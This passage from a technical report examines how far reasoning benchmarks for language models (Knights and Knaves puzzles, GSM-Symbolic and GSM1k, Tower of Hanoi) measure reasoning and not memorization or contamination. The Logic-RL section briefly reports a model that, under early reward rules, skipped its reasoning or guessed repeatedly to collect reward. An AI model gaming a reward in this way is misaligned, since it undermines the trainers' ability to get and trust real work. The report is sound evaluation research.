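Item recall would produce such errors, because the stored answer has everyone's role reversed. But the stored answer is also wrong after a change to the logic, and those changes reduce the models' accuracy much less. If anything, swapping the two words throughout should weaken recall, because it makes the text less like the original.

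Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may also have ignored the new definitions, because people think of knights as good characters. A solver that keeps the ordinary definitions can never reach the correct answer to a swapped puzzle by sound logic, because that answer makes every knight a liar and every knave truthful. Under the ordinary definitions, Oliver and Jacob's swapped puzzle has no solution.

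A model could also work out correctly who tells the truth but then give those people their usual label, "knights", which gives the same wrong answer that recall would produce.

Habit seems the most likely cause, whether it affected how the models read the definitions or how they named the roles. The habit could have come from the training puzzles rather than from ideas about knights, because every puzzle opened with the same definitions and the models learned that they could safely skip them. Such habits are not inevitable, though. Fascendini and colleagues estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro used inventive reasoning on only 3% of their altered riddles.

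A comprehension check such as "Do knights tell the truth on this island?" would show whether the models had noticed that the roles were swapped. New test puzzles with swapped roles would rule out recall of specific puzzles, and any answer that reversed every role would then point to a habit of treating knights as truth-tellers. Invented role names would remove the associations of "knight". Xie and colleagues considered the swap somewhat adversarial and based their main conclusions on the other changes.

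### From test to training material

The features that make these puzzles convenient for testing also suit them to training, especially reinforcement learning, which needs many problems whose answers a program can check.

In *Logic-RL*, a different group (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The model earned points for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. Under early versions of the rules, it skipped the reasoning or guessed repeatedly, so the researchers made the format stricter. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were not in the training data, it rose from 1% to 67%. The model's answers became about four times as long, and it began to check its work and try alternatives.

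Xie, Gao and colleagues also report relative gains of 125% on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and 38% on the easier AMC. Relative gains can be large when the starting score is low, which weakens what would otherwise be good evidence, under Gulliksen's rule about coaching, that the training improved reasoning and not only puzzle-solving. *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives absolute scores for a model also trained on Knights and Knaves alone. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, a relative gain of 50%, or two more problems out of 30. Its AMC score did not change. Across seven mathematics tests, it gained on three and lost on three, and its average rose from 44.5% to 45.8%. Training on seven kinds of puzzle together raised the average to 48.2%. Some transfer seems likely, but training on one puzzle type doesn't appear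 to produce much.

Logic-RL also used LiMem to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning raised LiMem quickly but improved test accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved test accuracy much more, with hardly any increase in LiMem. Xie, Gao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning leads the model to memorize, while reinforcement learning leads it to generalize.

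Two solvers that memorize nothing can show the same kind of contrast just because one improves more. Under the formula q(1 − q), LiMem rises from 0.15 to 0.25 for a solver with no memory that improves from 19% to 50% accuracy, but falls to 0.10 for one that improves from 19% to 89%. Equal LiMem scores also don't imply equal memorization, since accuracies of 20% and 80% both give 0.16. The conclusion may still be right, but supporting it would require LiMem scores for both models on puzzles they had not trained on.

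### Are the puzzles absent from training data?

Many researchers now train models on these puzzles. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used 80,000 puzzles with five to seven people, and *Sequential Beats Joint* (2026) used 20,000 with six. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) used them to prepare models for other training, because they require only basic logic. *GIFT* (2026) used puzzles with four to eight people and tested on larger ones.

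Researchers still describe Knights and Knaves puzzles as a way to avoid memorization. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) states that the puzzles let researchers "clearly separate true reasoning ability from memorization." Shen, Milani and colleagues chose them for *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026) partly because the puzzles are "not likely to be in pretraining".

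That is wrong as a claim about this type of puzzle. The University of Hong Kong hosts 382 computer-generated Knights and Knaves puzzles, without answers, that begin with the same two sentences as the puzzles of Xie, Huang and colleagues. SchoolNova's 2021 school worksheet, *Logic I. Knights and Knaves*, directed pupils to the university's puzzle pages. Textbook chapters also cover these puzzles, such as Kansas State University's *Knights and Knaves*. Xie, Huang and colleagues' puzzles are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with answers and worked steps. The first two-person puzzle listed there, about Zoey and Oliver, also appears with its solution in *Logic-RL* and the 2026 paper on formally verifiable steps.

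The assumption is more reasonable for particular items and models. Shen and colleagues' puzzle experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, released in September 2024, a month before Xie, Huang and colleagues posted their study. Before Shen and colleagues trained it, the model solved only 6.5% of the puzzles, so any text about knights and knaves in its pretraining data had not helped much. Shen and colleagues' study also concerns what a model forgets during reinforcement learning, and its conclusions don't depend on the puzzles being completely new.

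Newer models may already be familiar with the variants from training on generated puzzles. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer a library of over 100 puzzle generators, including one for Knights and Knaves. They say it eliminates concerns about memorization because no two puzzles are identical, but a model can become familiar with a task without seeing the same puzzle twice. One public training file, Hugging Face's *training knight knave 2*, contains puzzles about sages and fools, a pair that Xie, Huang and colleagues use for their new role names. A model trained on this file might be consistent under that change only because it had practised on puzzles with those names.

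Outsiders would also have trouble finding out which puzzles a developer used. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on known puzzles and then tried to identify them. Existing methods, which mostly look for text the model predicts unusually well, did little better than guessing, because reinforcement learning rewards results and does not train the model to reproduce a text. Their own method prompts the model for a second, different solution and checks whether its certainty rises and falls in the same pattern as in the first, which suggests that the model has settled on one way of solving the puzzle. This worked better, but it identifies individual puzzles a model trained on, so it can't rule out training on others from the same generator.

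### What a high score means after training

The table shows percentage accuracy as Logic-RL reported it in February 2025.

| Model | 2 people | 5 people | 8 people | Average, 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 99 | 95 | 83 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after Logic-RL | 99 | 92 | 67 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 78 | 83 | 81 |
| o1 | 83 | 38 | 20 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 32 | 11 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49 | 11 | 1 | 19 |

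Reported scores for o1 need some caution because they differ widely. Xie, Huang and colleagues report that o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles and 67% of eighteen-person puzzles, while Logic-RL reports that it solved 20% of eight-person puzzles. Such a large difference probably comes from the model version, its settings or the required answer format rather than the puzzles.

All these models are now old, and puzzles of this size do little to distinguish strong models. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, even the three-billion-parameter model reached 93.4% on puzzles with three to seven people after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 96.6% when it also kept training on its earlier successes.

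The small Qwen model's average after Logic-RL is higher than DeepSeek-R1's, but hardly anyone would conclude that it reasons better, because it had practised this type of puzzle intensively. In Kane's terms, it is still sound to generalise from its score to other puzzles from the same generator, but the case for extrapolating to reasoning outside the test is now much weaker. The score now depends heavily on how much practice each model has had, which developers seldom disclose. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by giving every model the same practice puzzles, then testing them on islands with a rule none had practised, such as a third kind of inhabitant who alternates between truth and lies.

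## School mathematics problems with changed names and numbers

Researchers can also write a program that gives the problems in an existing test new names and numbers. The best-known such study used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). People wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps and need only the four basic operations. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 4 × 24 ÷ 16 = 6. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all, and estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors.

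GSM8K became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Its problems and solutions have been online since 2021, so later models may well have trained on them.

### One hundred templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 randomly chosen test problems into templates by replacing their names and numbers with variables. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants. In one template, a woman has x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to T, so the tube contains T − x − y − z balls.

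| | Original | One variant | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks (x) | 31 | 71 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals (y) | 8 | 47 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings (z) | 9 | 30 | 5 to 100 |
| All toys (T) | 62 | 238 | 100 to 500 |
| Answer | 14 | 90 | 85 to 200 |

Two harder versions add clauses that require more work. For example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. With one added clause, the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes $24. With a second added clause, bills over $10 get a 25% discount, and the answer becomes $18.

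The last version adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, 21 of them open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. Every prompt contained eight worked examples. The table gives percentage accuracy for seven of the models.

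| Model | Originals | Variants | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
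| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy, usually by far more than any other change that kept the answer the same.

In their abstract, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. At the end of the paper, they write more cautiously that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning".

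They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which excludes imitating steps the solver has met before. By this report's broader definition, a pupil who has practised many such problems and solves one with new numbers is reasoning, but arguably not by theirs. On their definition, even a model whose accuracy doesn't drop when the names and numbers change might only be imitating.

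### How precise is a score on 100 questions?

A model that gets 85 of 100 questions right might have done better or worse on another 100. If the questions are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points. A 95% interval therefore extends about seven points either way, from 78% to 92%. Only six of the 25 models lost more than seven points on the variants.

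With 5,000 variants, the same formula gives a standard error of half a point, but variants of one template are not independent. A model that fails the toy problem with one set of numbers will often fail it with another. If the correlation between answers to variants of the same template is 0.5, the 5,000 variants provide only as much information as 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 196 independent questions.

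Comparing each original problem with its own variants reduces the uncertainty again, because problems from the same template tend to be similarly difficult. The seven-point interval is therefore only a rough estimate of the uncertainty in a drop in accuracy.

Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100, one from each template, and used a one-sample t-test to check whether a model's average accuracy on these sets differed from its accuracy on the originals. The test treats the original accuracy as a fixed number, although it comes from a single set of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals and averaged 82.1% on the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points. The standard error of that average is 3.38/√50 = 0.48 points, so the original score is about 12 standard errors above it. Compared with the other sets of 100, however, the original score is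 5.9/3.38 = 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is only mildly surprising.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* and compared the two accuracies with a test that allows for chance variation in both. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. They also tested the largest recent model from each of seven families together and found modest evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047).

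Two of the four significant results may come from errors in the published table. The table lists Gemma 7B as falling from 50.0% on the original problems to 25.6% on the variants, and Llama 3 8B as rising from 61.0% to 74.6%. Each model's variant score and standard deviation are identical to those of its instruction-tuned version, a separate model trained further to follow requests. A later test of Gemma 7B found 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

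Mirzadeh and colleagues had also been struck by how much scores varied between sets of variants. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. But if a model answers independent questions with 79% accuracy, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 questions. The observed gap is smaller because the model nearly always answers some templates correctly and others incorrectly. Ivanova and colleagues add that scores vary more as accuracy falls towards 50%, so the wider spread on the versions with added clauses is not evidence of pattern matching.

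### The reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of the paper that the disagreement is about what reasoning is. In their view, whether a solver gets a problem right should depend almost entirely on whether it understands the problem, not on chance, so changing the names should not change the result. They show that Gemma 2 9B does not behave this way, but acknowledge that the drops in accuracy they report are not statistically significant under the assumptions Ivanova and colleagues prefer.

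The point about consistency is fair, since a new name doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But it doesn't justify the t-test. If incidental details can change a model's answers, they also affected its answers to the original problems, so its score on those problems is not a fixed number. Inconsistency is also weak evidence of memorization, for the same reason that the memorization score for Knights and Knaves puzzles is.

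### A regression that allows for templates

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open-weight models again and analysed every answer with a mixed model. This is a regression that combines an effect of interest with random differences between groups, here the templates. For a question from template t,

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁V + uₜ.

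P is the probability of a right answer, and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. uₜ is how much easier or harder template t is than average, and the regression assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution. β₁ is the change in the log-odds of a right answer between an original and a variant of the same template. e^β₁ is the corresponding odds ratio, which is below 1 if variants are harder.

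To estimate uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates with replacement, kept all the questions from each one together, and refitted the regression. They repeated this 2,000 times for each model.

For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.4%, and the odds ratio was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.79). The effect looks larger as an odds ratio than as a drop in accuracy because many templates are so easy or so hard for the model that even a large change in the odds barely affects accuracy. A template one standard deviation easier than average had about 18 times the odds of a correct answer.

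Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop when tested separately. Twenty tests would produce about one false positive by chance, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the drop is much less common than the original study implied. That is a little too strong, because a drop can still be real when it is not statistically significant. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, had a non-significant drop of 7.1 points. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. Every model answered the same questions, so these results are not independent. They suggest that the variants were somewhat harder for these models than the originals, but they don't show why.

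### Larger numbers

One reason is that the variants contain larger numbers. The toy template's totals start at 100, so it cannot reproduce the original question, whose total was 62. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in all the questions and found a clear shift toward larger numbers in the variants. At the size where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers no larger than that is 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

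Mirzadeh and colleagues judged that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly" in the variants. As evidence that arithmetic was not the problem, they reported that Gemma 2 9B Instruct got 98.9% of the equations in its solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. Even this small difference accumulates over a solution. With four calculations per problem, the chance of getting all of them right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%.

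Ivanova and colleagues used a separate test of addition to estimate the effect of the number ranges in the toy template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original numbers, compared with 82.1% with the published ranges. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop in the original study. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference would be less than one point. One template isn't enough to estimate how much arithmetic matters across all 100, so a regression is more useful for that.

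Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. For the original toy problem, this gives

log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 5.1,

and for the variant it gives 7.4. They then put this measure, written γ, into the regression after subtracting its average:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂(γ − average γ) + uₜ.

Now β₁ compares originals with variants that have numbers of similar size. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74, so the larger numbers in the toy variant would alone roughly halve the odds.

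| Model | Odds ratio for variants | After controlling for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

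Controlling for number size made the drop non-significant in four of the eight models. In Phi-3.5-mini, larger numbers seem to account for much of the drop. Gemma 2B's odds ratio barely moved, however, so its loss of significance is weak evidence about the cause. Only Phi-2's result remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Changing the prompt

Długosz and colleagues also gave these eight models four other prompts. Two kept the worked solutions in ordinary language, one with new wording and the other with headings for the given quantities, the goal and the solution. The other two asked for a short program, which a computer then ran, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic.

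In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. It remained significant for Phi-2 with both language prompts, for Gemma 2B with the reworded language prompt, and, barely, for Phi-3.5-mini with one of the program prompts. With number size also controlled for, three of the 32 results were significant.

| Prompt | Phi-2, originals | Phi-2, variants | Phi-3.5-mini, originals | Phi-3.5-mini, variants |
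|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 39.7 | 87.0 | 79.4 |
| Reworded | 45.0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 72.8 |
| With headings | 63.0 | 46.0 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Simple program | 63.0 | 66.6 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Program with headings | 66.0 | 63.8 | 83.0 | 80.1 |

The drop is hard to attribute to a single cause, as Phi-2's results show. Its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% when it could write a program, while its accuracy on the originals hardly changed. This suggests that arithmetic contributed to the drop, even though controlling for number size had made little difference. The measure of number size may miss much of the difficulty because it leaves out carrying, fractions and intermediate results. Phi-2 also left many questions blank with the standard prompt but not with the other language prompts, so part of its low score was unrelated to arithmetic or reasoning.

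Phi-3.5-mini has a different pattern. Rewording the worked examples lowered its score by 14 points on the originals but by less than seven on the variants. A model that had memorized the originals with solutions in the usual format might well show this pattern, though with only 100 originals the difference could be due to chance.

A drop in accuracy on the variants can also disappear because the model scores so low on the originals that it has little accuracy left to lose. Llama 3 8B, for example, got 55% of the originals right with the standard prompt but only 21% and 16% with the new language prompts, mostly because it often returned nothing.

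### A newly written test

Templates change the numbers but keep the wording of the public problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model. They called this test GSM1k and kept it private.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" compares models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems. Most of the work went into making the two tests equally hard. The researchers matched the number of steps, and because the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, they discarded some until the answer sizes matched too. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. When shown four old problems and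 one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that were released before GSM8K or trained without it also did about equally well on both tests.

The largest drops in accuracy were about eight percentage points, and several models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy consistently. At 85% accuracy, chance would usually produce a difference of less than three points between tests of this size, so it is unlikely to explain a drop of eight. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lost little or no accuracy.

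Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This is consistent with models having memorized some test problems, but there were exceptions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and lost almost no accuracy, while a model with no obvious sign of having been trained on the problems was among those that lost the most. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data that resembles GSM8K, or choose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Either practice could raise the score without the model recalling specific problems.

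Phi-2 lost six points on GSM1k, much less than on the GSM-Symbolic variants, and still solved over half of the new problems. The prompts differed, so the two drops are not strictly comparable. But GSM1k has matched answer sizes, so a smaller drop there is what one would expect if arithmetic caused part of the drop on GSM-Symbolic.

### What the drops support

Contamination plausibly inflated some models' scores on GSM8K, and GSM1k is the best evidence for this. The effect was a few points in most affected models and close to zero in the strongest ones. GSM-Symbolic is weaker evidence because its variants differ from the original problems in the size of their numbers as well as in familiarity.

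Good evidence supports the claim that larger numbers cause more errors in small models from 2024. Długosz and colleagues examined eight models closely and found that number size predicted errors in four with the standard prompt, in six with the reworded prompt, and in none when a computer did the calculations. Whether this effect matters depends on the construct being tested. Arithmetic is part of what a school mathematics test is meant to measure, but it is an auxiliary demand in a test of whether a model can find the right steps.

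Gemma 2 9B Instruct solved about 80% of problems with combinations of numbers it had almost certainly never seen, so it must usually have found steps that work for other numbers. The data therefore do not support the claim that models cannot reason. However, the model may have learned those steps from thousands of similar problems, and neither test rules out task familiarity. A high score on the variants shows that a model can apply familiar methods to new numbers, which is some evidence of reasoning but far from a general test of it.

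The versions with added clauses don't support the stronger claim either. They need more steps, so even a solver that reasons well can be expected to lose some accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues report that accuracy falls faster with each added clause, and take this as a sign of pattern matching. But only about half of the 25 models lost more accuracy with the second clause than with the first. Phi-2, for example, lost 18 points with the first and 14 with the second. Another model, o1-preview, lost no accuracy overall. A larger loss with the second clause would not be surprising anyway, because a single clause can add more than one step.

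### Is the irrelevant clause really irrelevant?

Ivanova and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant clause significantly lowered the accuracy of all 25 models. The drops are much too large to be explained by slightly larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues did not study problems with an added clause.

Some of the wrong answers are clear mistakes. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies, adds that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. o1-preview calculated last year's total instead. Other problems are ambiguous. In one, someone buys 10 loaves and 10 muffins, and the problem asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it was meant to affect the calculation.

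*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 variants. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant and accepted only 117. On those, the three models' accuracy fell by zero to two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

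Many of the rejected clauses were faulty. One stated that officials had later reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which changes the score. Badly written clauses can therefore cause a large drop by themselves, and nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were faulty in this way.

However, the audit uses a language model as judge. If language models share a tendency to treat certain irrelevant details as relevant, the judge will call those details ambiguous, and the audit will remove the items on which models fail. A second judge model accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and there was still no detectable drop, which is reassuring but doesn't solve the problem. Giving the same items to people would solve it. If people also subtracted the small kiwis, the clause would be misleading for any reader. Fascendini and colleagues gave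 altered riddles to people, who handled them much better than models did.

Telling models what to expect would also help. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), an earlier study of small irrelevant additions, found that models did better when told in the prompt that they could ignore irrelevant information. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly gave models eight solved problems in the prompt, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant clauses. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This counts against the idea that these small models were only making a sensible guess about what the asker meant.

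Other results for newer models are mixed. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models stayed accurate on four-step logic problems with up to 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no errors with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules. Including an irrelevant rule in a logic problem doesn't imply that the solver should use it, so these results suggest that extra material alone is not the main difficulty. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models write more and become less accurate as the distracting material becomes more similar to the question. The models may be failing to reason about relevance or, again, the material may be confusing even to a careful reader.

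### Recent scores

GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the GSM-Symbolic variants in 2024, so the test has little room to distinguish today's strongest models. Researchers now use it mainly for small ones. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.9% before further training, 70.7% after ordinary training on worked solutions, and 79.6% after training that focused on how the quantities in a problem are related. The paper presents the last gain as a sign that the model relies less on memorized patterns. But a model can also improve on the variants by getting better at mathematics, so the gain should be judged by how much it narrowed the gap between scores on the original problems and the variants.

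*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares three open models' accuracy on 800 original GSM8K problems and 800 variants. Accuracy on the variants was lower by an average of 1.4 points when the models wrote out their working, and by 4.3 points when they had to answer at once. Recall of stored answers could explain the larger drop, but so could the difficulty of doing larger sums without writing them down. Qwen2.5 7B, at least, is unlikely to have memorized most of the answers, because it solved only 23.1% of the original problems without written working.

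Accuracy apparently drops more in some languages other than English. MGSM-Pro gives each problem from a multilingual version of GSM8K five sets of names, numbers and irrelevant details. According to a summary from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, changing the digits greatly reduced models' accuracy in many languages with little training text. If larger numbers were the only cause, the drops would probably be more similar across languages.

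Researchers still cite the original drop in scores as evidence of memorization, as in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (November 2026). Its experiments use the GSM-Symbolic generator in Reasoning Gym, a public library. Because anyone can use that generator to make training problems, equal scores on originals and variants may only mean that a model was trained on both kinds of problem.

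## Tower of Hanoi and the claim that reasoning collapses

Adding a clause to a school mathematics problem adds an uncertain number of steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple study that shares four authors with the earlier GSM-Symbolic paper, used puzzles in which the number of steps is usually known exactly. It reported that reasoning models solve small versions of these puzzles but fail completely above a certain size. The study drew press coverage and quick rebuttals, and much of the argument has been about the Tower of Hanoi.

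### A puzzle with a known procedure

A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move N disks, the solver first moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the middle peg, then moves the largest disk to the third peg, and finally moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

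M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1.

One disk takes one move, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and twenty take 1,048,575.

With three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, the solution is: 1 to the third peg, 2 to the middle, 1 to the middle, 3 to the third, 1 to the first, 2 to the third, 1 to the third. Disk 1 moves every other turn and always goes around the pegs in the same direction. On the turns in between, there is only one legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. Anyone who knows this pattern can solve the puzzle for any number of disks without planning ahead.

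### The Apple study

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles and raised the size N of each.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to the third peg | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a row with one empty cell | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
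| Blocks World | Interleave two stacks of blocks into one | Roughly proportional to N |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out long working. Some results also include o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program carried out the moves in each answer and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

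On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Claude with thinking solved nearly all puzzles with five disks and almost none with eight or more. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until about the size at which they began to fail. Beyond that they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

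Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities". They treat a larger number of disks, N, as a more complex problem with the same logic, and so take failure at large N as evidence of a limit of reasoning. But a larger N also requires more moves, which gives a model more chances to make an error.

### What a constant error rate predicts

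If a model knows the procedure perfectly and gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the N-disk puzzle with probability p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | Practically 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size will solve about 81% at the next, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. This looks like a collapse on a graph, even though the model's reasoning hasn't changed. Conversely, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that once steps are fairly reliable, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of the tasks a model can finish. In the Tower of Hanoi,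 a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move can handle about three more disks.

Some of the Apple results closely fit a constant error rate per move. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and almost none at nine. If its error rate per move were constant, a model that solved 18.2% of attempts at eight disks, which take 255 moves, would solve 3.3% at nine disks, which take 511. A model with a 3.3% success rate would fail all of 25 attempts more than 40% of the time.

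Claude's results fit a constant error rate less well. At eight disks, failing models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved only about half of the five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, whereas a constant rate predicts no difference. Its individual moves evidently became less reliable in larger puzzles. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* likewise found that accuracy per step is not constant over a long task. Compounding error could produce the collapse by itself, but in Claude's case something else that grows with the number of disks probably contributed. Possible causes include poorer reasoning and the length of the answer.

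### A rebuttal that was meant as a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the failures came from the design of the experiments. The first version listed the language model Claude Opus as an author, and a revised version removed the name because the preprint server doesn't allow language models as authors. Lawsen later said that the paper was a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". Many readers took the paper seriously. Shin (2025) presented it to a machine learning journal club as work by Anthropic researchers and had to publish a correction.

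The joke contains sound objections, but none of them should rest on its authority. Better evidence now exists for most of them, including a replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee and colleagues also answered their critics in a revised version of the Apple paper.

### Did the models run out of room?

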